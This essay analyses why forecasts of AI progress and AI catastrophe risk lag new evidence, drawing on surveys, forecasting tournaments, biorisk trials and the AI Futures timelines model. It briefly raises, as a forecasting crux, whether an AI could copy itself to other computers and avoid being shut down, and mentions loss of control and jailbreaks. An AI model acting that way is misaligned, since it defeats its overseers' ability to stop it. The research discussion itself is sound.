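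Some forecasts have overestimated the speed of even AI's technical progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 they had raised this to about 75%, a rate at which a year of the scenario takes sixteen months. The scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so a pace somewhat below 100% was not surprising.

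### Forecasting again after a miss

Forecasters who update slowly should tend to miss in the same direction again. Only a few groups have returned to similar questions after a miss, and their results differ.

In 2021 Steinhardt found even Hypermind's forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, but a year later he was well calibrated. He attributes the improvement in experts' forecasts partly to effort, because in the first year he was comparing formal forecasts with opinions from hallway conversations. Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH but repeated their mistake on MMLU, despite having an extra month and a public warning from Steinhardt that their median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he expected from combining the methods of two existing models. A commenter asked whether the Hypermind average still included first-year forecasts that nobody had updated, which would make staleness part of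 the reason for the second miss.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are the clearest case of slow updating. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Then Minerva reached 50%. In the second stage, around October and three months after Minerva, they raised their forecasts but still gave the eventual result only a 9.3% chance. Experts who had seen the same news gave it 21.4%. Some superforecasters may have run out of time in the first stage, so their early forecasts might understate what they knew, but their second-stage forecasts were still much too low.

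LEAP's experts forecast too little progress in mathematics in the summer of 2025, in programming that winter and, most likely, on the time horizon in the spring of 2026. These were different questions, and the panel had little feedback on its mathematics forecasts when it made its programming forecasts. But by the spring, panellists could have known about GPT-5.2's programming score and the rise in FrontierMath results. Superforecasters seem to have learned more from the record than experts did. They were more cautious about AI than the experts in 2022, but in 2026 their median date for an eight-hour time horizon was 2028, two years before the experts'.

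Todd reports that his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected his mistakes in late 2025, and his time-horizon forecast supports that. But Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast in January 2026 that the time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by 5 March she considered this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She had deliberately gone above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours. METR had since estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach 24 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the exact number literally. AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25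 January, before Opus 4.6 came out, and its forecasts resolve at the end of December.

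## Do estimates of catastrophe change when capability forecasts change?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have moved much less than forecasts of what AI can do. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimate was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But forecasters often give much higher figures when researchers ask them directly how a new capability would affect the risk. In one study of biological risk, AI had already acquired such a capability by the time the results came out.

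### A risk figure that was old on publication

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. The participants then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, reach some level of ability by early 2026. For the scenario in which AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

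Most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on this test until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then had virologists take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, three months before the study came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably met a second of the thirteen conditions by giving good answers to long questions about biological threats.

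The 0.3% estimate was out of date because it depended on a forecast about AI. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists by early 2026, can give AI at most a 20% chance of matching them by then, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI has matched them, the expert can keep the overall estimate at 0.3% only by cutting the 1.5% estimate by four fifths.

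But a reader can't simply replace 0.3% with 1.5%. Someone who expected this result after 2030 and has to imagine it in early 2026 will probably also imagine that AI has advanced quickly in the rest of biology. AI may instead have done well because the test was easier than the experts thought, which would make the result a weaker sign of danger.

The right figure also depends on safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. But o3 matched the virologists almost a year earlier than the scenario assumed, which leaves more time for misuse before 2028.

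### What a laboratory trial did to the estimate

A written test may also be a poor measure of what people can do in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs from summer 2025, some of which had their safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the LLM group (four people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (five people). The trial shows no sign that the models helped, but so few people succeeded that it can't rule out that the models nearly tripled the success rate.

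Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study, even though o3 had matched the virologists in the meantime and the new definition was slightly wider. The two studies surveyed different groups, and the second may have thought written tests mattered less. Still, comparing the two medians would not reveal that an event had occurred that experts had expected to multiply the risk by five.

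Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed, so the true figure was a large surprise. Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A fall of a third seems reasonable, because the trial measured models from 2025 and the forecasters expected later ones to help more by 2028. Their median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Participants had also seen one another's forecasts by the time they answered again, which may explain part of the change.

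### How much faster progress should add

In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked panellists about AI catastrophes of every kind. A global catastrophe here means more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. Panellists gave one estimate for slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans. The slow and rapid columns below show the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the last two columns combine them.

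| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | If rapid progress has a 23% chance | If rapid progress has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.29% | 0.54% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.9% | 3% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.8% | 6% |

The combined figures are only illustrative. For 2100, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% = 3.8%, and a 50% chance gives 6%. The calculation treats 23% as a probability, but it is the share of votes that LEAP's experts expected the rapid scenario to receive in 2030. They expected about half of the votes to go to a scenario between slow and rapid, which the calculation treats as slow.

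Averaging the median forecasts for each scenario doesn't necessarily give the median overall forecast, either. Suppose three experts give 1%, 2% and 5% for slow progress and, in the same order, 20%, 3% and 10% for rapid progress. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in LEAP, and if the two scenarios are equally likely, their average is 6%. But averaging each expert's two forecasts gives 10.5%, 2.5% and 7.5%, and the median of those is 7.5%.

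Even with these simplifications, the table shows roughly how much a risk estimate should change. If experts raised their probability of rapid progress from 23% to 50%, their estimate for 2100 should rise by more than half and their estimate for 2030 should nearly double. Less extreme harms depend less on the speed of progress. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about 50% more. The estimated risk of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. So when capability forecasts change, old estimates of catastrophe may be further off than old estimates of less extreme harms.

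Panellists who were optimistic about AI and those who were pessimistic agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules.

### Why the 5% stayed the same

AI Impacts has asked researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results for the worst outcome:

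| Survey | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | – | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2047 |

The wording of the question partly explains the steady median. Respondents answer on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point, so their timelines can affect the answer only indirectly, for example through the time left to prepare. A researcher could consistently move their HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 and keep their extinction estimate at 5%.

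Some of AI Impacts' other questions ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, without assuming HLMI. The 2022 versions set no deadline, so earlier arrival of HLMI adds little to the total probability. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) added a version limited to the next 100 years, but both 2047 and 2060 fall well within that period.

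The median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, even though the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell by ten percentage points. If that share had instead risen by slightly more than two points, over half would have given at least 10%, and the median would have doubled. Answers cluster on round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can stay the same after a large change in opinion and jump after a small one. In the LEAP illustration, someone who rounds to the nearest 5% would report 5% both before and after the increase from 3.8% to 6%.

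The mean fell from 14% to 9% as HLMI timelines shortened, although LEAP's estimates suggest it should have risen. Researchers may have been reassured by the 2023 public letters about AI safety and by governments' growing interest in regulation. But they also gave slightly less weight, on average, to extremely good outcomes, so they may instead have become more moderate. As with the HLMI dates, different people answered each time.

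### Wording, audience and format

Small differences in a question's wording can change estimates more than a year of AI news does. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, and others about the same outcome resulting from *human inability to control AI*. The second question covers only some of the ways the first could come true, so its answers should be no higher. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

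The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of the broader question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' mean of 16.2% in 2023. The gap is partly due to more than two years of AI progress, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend. Attendees also chose from ranges instead of typing a number, which may have pulled some answers towards the middle.

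"Catastrophe" can also mean very different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carries on as usual, counting any event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Six months later, LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress. The lower figure doesn't mean that experts had become less worried, because the two studies defined catastrophe differently.

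LEAP's figures for smaller events are much closer to those of the first study. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Assuming such an event does happen by 2050, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031.

The largest known effect comes from asking for odds instead of percentages. In 2022, alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction. Some people answered with a percentage and others with odds, such as "1 in 1,000". A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that estimates given as odds were six orders of magnitude lower, a difference that would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

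The format may not explain the whole gap. Another reader thought that the examples of very unlikely events in the odds version could have had a larger effect than the odds themselves. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the gap but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, since the experts mostly had considered views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even a gap of three orders of magnitude instead of six would mean their answers differed by a factor of 1,000. A difference between a risk given as odds and an earlier one given as a percentage is therefore not reliable evidence of a revision.

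Rounding can also hide revisions. If a form accepts only whole percentages, a person whose estimated probability of extinction rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, will write 0% both times.

### Two attempts to change forecasters' minds

In the tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most over AI. Superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%.

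Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Some later blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they remembered the reasoning less clearly. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Many participants had hardly discussed the arguments, so the lack of convergence is poor evidence that they had ignored good ones.

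Two other results suggest that estimates of AI risk may respond only weakly to news about AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of each answer probably reflected a general view of how dangerous the world is. The participants most and least worried about AI also made mostly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes would do little to settle their disagreement.

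The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more discussion, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together eleven "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100:

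| Group | At the start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Disagreement about when AI will become powerful doesn't explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

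Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Many AI capability milestones were weak cruxes, as were AI's near-term economic effects. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

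Some individual changes are larger than that average. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some warning sign at 20%. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.4% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.4% if it didn't, which averages 1% when weighted by probability. Tripling an estimate is a strong response to one event, but the sceptic would still be far below 20%.

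### When is a steady estimate reasonable?

Forecasters who already expect powerful AI by 2100 can't raise that probability much in response to earlier timelines. If a sceptic raised the probability of powerful AI from 90% to 100% and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Earlier arrival can still affect the risk by leaving less time to prepare, as LEAP's panellists argued, but to estimate that effect a forecaster has to judge how well people will use the time.

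A more capable model can also increase the danger from AI while making people more careful. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release. In June 2026, two days after LEAP's ninth wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A forecaster who heard about a stronger model and the restrictions on it together could reasonably have left a risk estimate unchanged.

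The concerned group would become less worried if AI kept improving until 2030 and evaluators still found no sign that it could copy itself and resist shutdown. Progress in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, could also lower an estimate while capabilities rise.

However, these effects have to be large to cancel out faster progress. In the LEAP illustration, greater confidence in rapid progress raised the risk from 3.8% to 6%. To bring it back to 3.8%, safeguards would have to cut the risk by more than a third in both scenarios. Safeguards could offset one capability jump this way, but it would be a coincidence if they offset every one. An unchanged estimate is more convincing when the forecaster can name the good news that offset the bad. A survey that collects only the final number can't show whether respondents weighed such news or repeated their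 old figure out of habit.

Some explanations from participants in the 2023 project suggest that their estimates would change slowly, because they started from premises that a new benchmark score hardly affects. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived.

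Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This makes sense if peers are likely to have noticed something important, but if everyone waits for everyone else, the combined estimate will move late.

The evidence for slow updating is therefore weaker for estimates of catastrophe than for forecasts of benchmark scores. The 5% in AI Impacts' surveys comes from questions on which timelines have little direct effect, and the 2023 project mostly tested how people respond to arguments. The repeated 0.3% for biological risk is more suspicious, because it was for a year in the near future and experts had said in advance that a particular result would raise it. But the later laboratory trial makes even that figure easier to defend.

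Estimates for the next few years should respond most to capability jumps. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A change like this may not show up in an estimate of the risk by 2100. Someone who used to expect a 5% risk spread over the 2040s, and now expects it before 2030, will give the same estimate for the whole century.

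## How do model-based forecasts fall behind?

A quantitative model calculates its forecast from measurements and assumptions, so its owners can rerun it the day a new result comes out, without waiting for a panel to answer. But the new forecast still depends on whatever they haven't updated. The model may use months-old data or a number somebody guessed years ago, or its equations may leave out something that has since become important.

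### Cotra's compute model

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early model in 2020, while she was at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI with the methods of the time. She then forecast how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The forecast date is when a developer can first afford the training. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

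According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on spending and prices but badly wrong about algorithms. She assumed they would become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, a tripling. She noted at the time that she had done very little research on this input.

Suppose that, with today's algorithms, human-level AI would need a trillion times as much computing as developers can now afford. If the computing they can afford grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve by 30% a year, the wait is 18 years. If algorithms improve by 200% a year, it is less than 12. A forecaster who updated prices and spending every month but kept the 30% figure when the true rate was 200% would still be off by about six years.

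Cotra's model also left out the help that AI might give to AI research. Tom Davidson later added this feedback to a similar model, but he was about as wrong as Cotra on algorithms.

### From time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project released its current model in December 2025. The model's first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model measures AI's general ability by "effective compute", which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let a company get the same results with half the chips, its effective compute doubles without any new hardware.

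The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The modellers estimated how the time horizon grows with effective compute, and each chose the time horizon at which coding would be fully automated. The model then projects when effective compute will reach that level.

Along the way, AI speeds up its own development. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, and AI can also improve the company's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run. Together these determine research effort, and software efficiency S improves at the rate

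S^(1−β) × research effort.

When β is above zero, each percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Better software raises effective compute, which makes the AI better at research and so adds to research effort.

This loop starts slowly in the model because AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the company's average research taste hardly changes until AI overtakes a large part of the staff. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. A significant part of the difference came from expecting smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated, and that expectation proved wrong eleven months later.

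### April and August 2026

In the first revision, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because of new data from METR, which had added longer tasks to its test, removed flawed ones, and measured three new models. The faster trend was already partly known. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had noted that the doubling time might have dropped from seven months to between three and five in 2024, but this was based on only six data points.

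Two other changes involved more judgement. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new data. He also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. It starts from the 1.5-hour time horizon of April 2026 and assumes 2,000 working hours a year and a constant doubling time.

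| Doubling time | Time horizon needed | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 66 months |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 57 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 48 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 42 months |

Changing the doubling time alone shortens the wait by 18 months, twice as much as changing the requirement does. The real model gives earlier dates than this table because its doublings can speed up.

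The "second-quarter" revision came out in the middle of August, because the group had been busy with other publications. In it, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to estimate when coding will be automated. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A twofold uplift means that an engineer does two days' work in one. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace:

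wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 in August, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. These estimates imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Nobody knew the current uplift, which the formula needs as an input. METR had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but warned that these figures were probably too low. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in April. The formula gives a date of May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4. Staff surveys also implied that uplift minus 1 was doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. This caution was defensible,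 since METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's survey in May for its small sample and its framing. But correcting for a model that is above trend means assuming that progress will fall back to the trend.

The revenue method contained a similar assumption. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the modellers used five- to sevenfold because they expected growth to slow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of several leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

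The dates moved only a little. The median for an automated coder became November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident, although he had chosen the main inputs to each. Halstead pointed out that nobody had updated the input projections for computing and other resources since December, and he had since become more optimistic about investment. He and Lifland made their final forecasts later or less certain than the model's output to allow for mistakes they hadn't thought of.

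Old assumptions can make a forecast too early as well as too late. Until August, the model treated the current pace of progress as what humans would have achieved without AI. As AI began to help, this assumption made the forecast dates slightly too early, and the group corrected it.

### The November surprise

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to the company's records and staff. Lifland and colleagues then replaced their forecasts.

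METR first used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how fast the company's models were improving. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. Most of METR's team then judged, partly on confidential evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

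Some of that acceleration could have come from other causes, such as hiring. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of it came from AI. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. (This is different from making each employee 1.7 times as productive, which would do much less.)

When the group's model reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario, AI reached the same speed-up of 1.7 in about April 2027, five months later than in reality. In August the group had judged overall progress to be 10% to 30% slower than in the scenario, with the speed-up of research among the measures furthest behind.

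The group checked its August forecasts. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the authors thought one was likely to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

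### What conditioning on 1.7 does

The group could not wait to build a new model, so it filtered the old one. The modellers kept only the simulated runs in which AI's speed-up matched METR's estimate, and looked at when those runs produced a superhuman AI researcher. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
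| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date because AI already has good research taste in most of the runs that passed the filter. In the median run, it matched a typical human researcher by September. These runs also include the further speed-up as AI takes over more of the work. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the runs that passed both filters were accelerating less steeply.

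In Kokotajlo's version of filtering, however, fewer than 4 runs in 100 had a speed-up of at least 1.7, so the new date comes from the extreme runs of a model that had just failed. Filtering also treats the 1.7 as certain. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report such a figure if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as it was if the speed-up was lower. Someone who fully trusted the August model should then have raised the chance of a speed-up that large from 4% to only 29%. Filtering raises it to 100%, which makes sense only for someone who has also stopped trusting the model's 4%. Losing that trust was reasonable after such a large miss, but it is also a reason to give the February date less weight than the results of the simpler methods.

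### What the model got wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered whether the parameters or the equations were wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding AI that is just below the automated-coder level. They also inferred that each additional point on the capabilities index had recently been adding more uplift than the one before.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much research labour had sped up. Training compute was still growing at its old pace, so for overall progress to double, software progress had to more than double. If software normally supplies half of all progress, it must speed up threefold, and if it supplies two thirds, 2.5-fold. Cotra used a range of two to three. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI doesn't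 give them more of it. If labour and computing matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or four- to ninefold. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated that labour had sped up about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelvefold, in informal polls. Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 in November, and coding is probably where AI helps most. If METR and Cotra are even roughly right, the group's biggest mistake was its input for how much AI was already helping.

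Davidson reaches a similar diagnosis in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He splits the feedback loop into stages and concludes that the link from better AI to more research labour was much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view less on whether extra labour still helps when computing is scarce. A doubling of the pace rules out the most pessimistic views about computing bottlenecks, but bottlenecks could still appear later.

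### Was the evidence available earlier?

Mowshowitz argued that forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly how fast they were moving. He also thought some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

He has a point about staff reports, which the August model had discounted heavily. But some of the best evidence was private or came too late. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a public document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. That document came out about six weeks before METR's report, so the August forecasts could not have used it. He also observes that someone who looked only at released models could explain the data by a single jump at Mythos Preview. The unreleased models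 make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

Companies can also publish less precise information than they hold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. A modeller who read the public statement could reasonably have entered 1.3 or 1.9. The difference also mattered for safety, because Anthropic uses an AI-driven doubling of progress as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, although the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

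### How strong is the case for 1.7?

There is little public evidence for a speed-up of 1.7. The 1.9-fold rise in benchmark progress is at least based on a published curve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If 80% of that smaller acceleration came from AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be only 1.3.

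The 80% figure is even weaker, because it is METR's guess and Anthropic redacted most of the relevant evidence. The pace of progress can also change for other reasons. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024, when AI was probably giving researchers little help.

Forecasts also depend on individual data points. Forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same models, in which case they would add little independent evidence.

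None of this shows that METR was wrong, and most of its team had seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But the forecast for 2027 depends heavily on an estimate that outsiders can't check. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they were confident that these would not change the main conclusion.

### Models of harm

Models that estimate damage from AI can become outdated in the same ways. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm from each successful attack. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how these quantities would change if AI reached a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and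 BountyBench. A simulation combines the estimates into a range of possible harm.

Suppose 1,000 attackers each try four attacks a year, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000. These numbers and the chances of success below are invented for illustration.

| Best AI score on the benchmark | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 5% | $40 million |
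| 50% | 8% | $64 million |
| 80% | 12% | $96 million |

When a new model raises the best score from 50% to 80%, an analyst can enter the new score and get an updated estimate within minutes. The other inputs, including the number of attackers, the cost of an attack and the experts' view of what a score of 80% means, keep their old values. If the updated estimate is $96 million but AI has since allowed three times as many people to attempt attacks, the true figure is $288 million. If defenders have used AI to fix their software faster, the true figure could be well below $96 million.

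A benchmark score can stop being informative. The best result on Cybench was 82% at the end of 2025, which leaves little room for further increases. Once AI solves every problem in a benchmark, later systems can become far more dangerous without changing the forecast. METR's time horizon has a milder form of this problem. Cotra noted in March that its tasks were nearly too easy to tell the best models apart.

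An analyst can easily refresh the other inputs by asking SaferAI's language-model "experts" again whenever a benchmark changes. But the models' training data end at some date, so their estimates may reflect an outdated view of how criminals use AI unless the analyst supplies recent evidence. Human experts can account for new attacks, but somebody has to organise another round. Without one, a risk figure published in 2027 could combine a benchmark score from the previous week with judgements from 2025.

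## Is the lag caused by anchoring, inattention or herding?

Forecasters seem to fall behind mostly because they start from an old number and extend an old trend. Inattention matters too, mainly on platforms where people rarely revisit their forecasts. Evidence of herding among AI forecasters is thin, but nobody has tested for it properly. Psychologists and economists have studied all these causes in other fields, using better data than AI forecasting has produced so far.

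### Too little weight on strong evidence

Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random, draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. The chance that this is the mostly red bag is 97%. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968) reports that people in such experiments revise in the right direction but too little. As a rough rule, they need two to five observations to revise as much as they should after one. By that rule, they would put the chance at only 66% to 84%.

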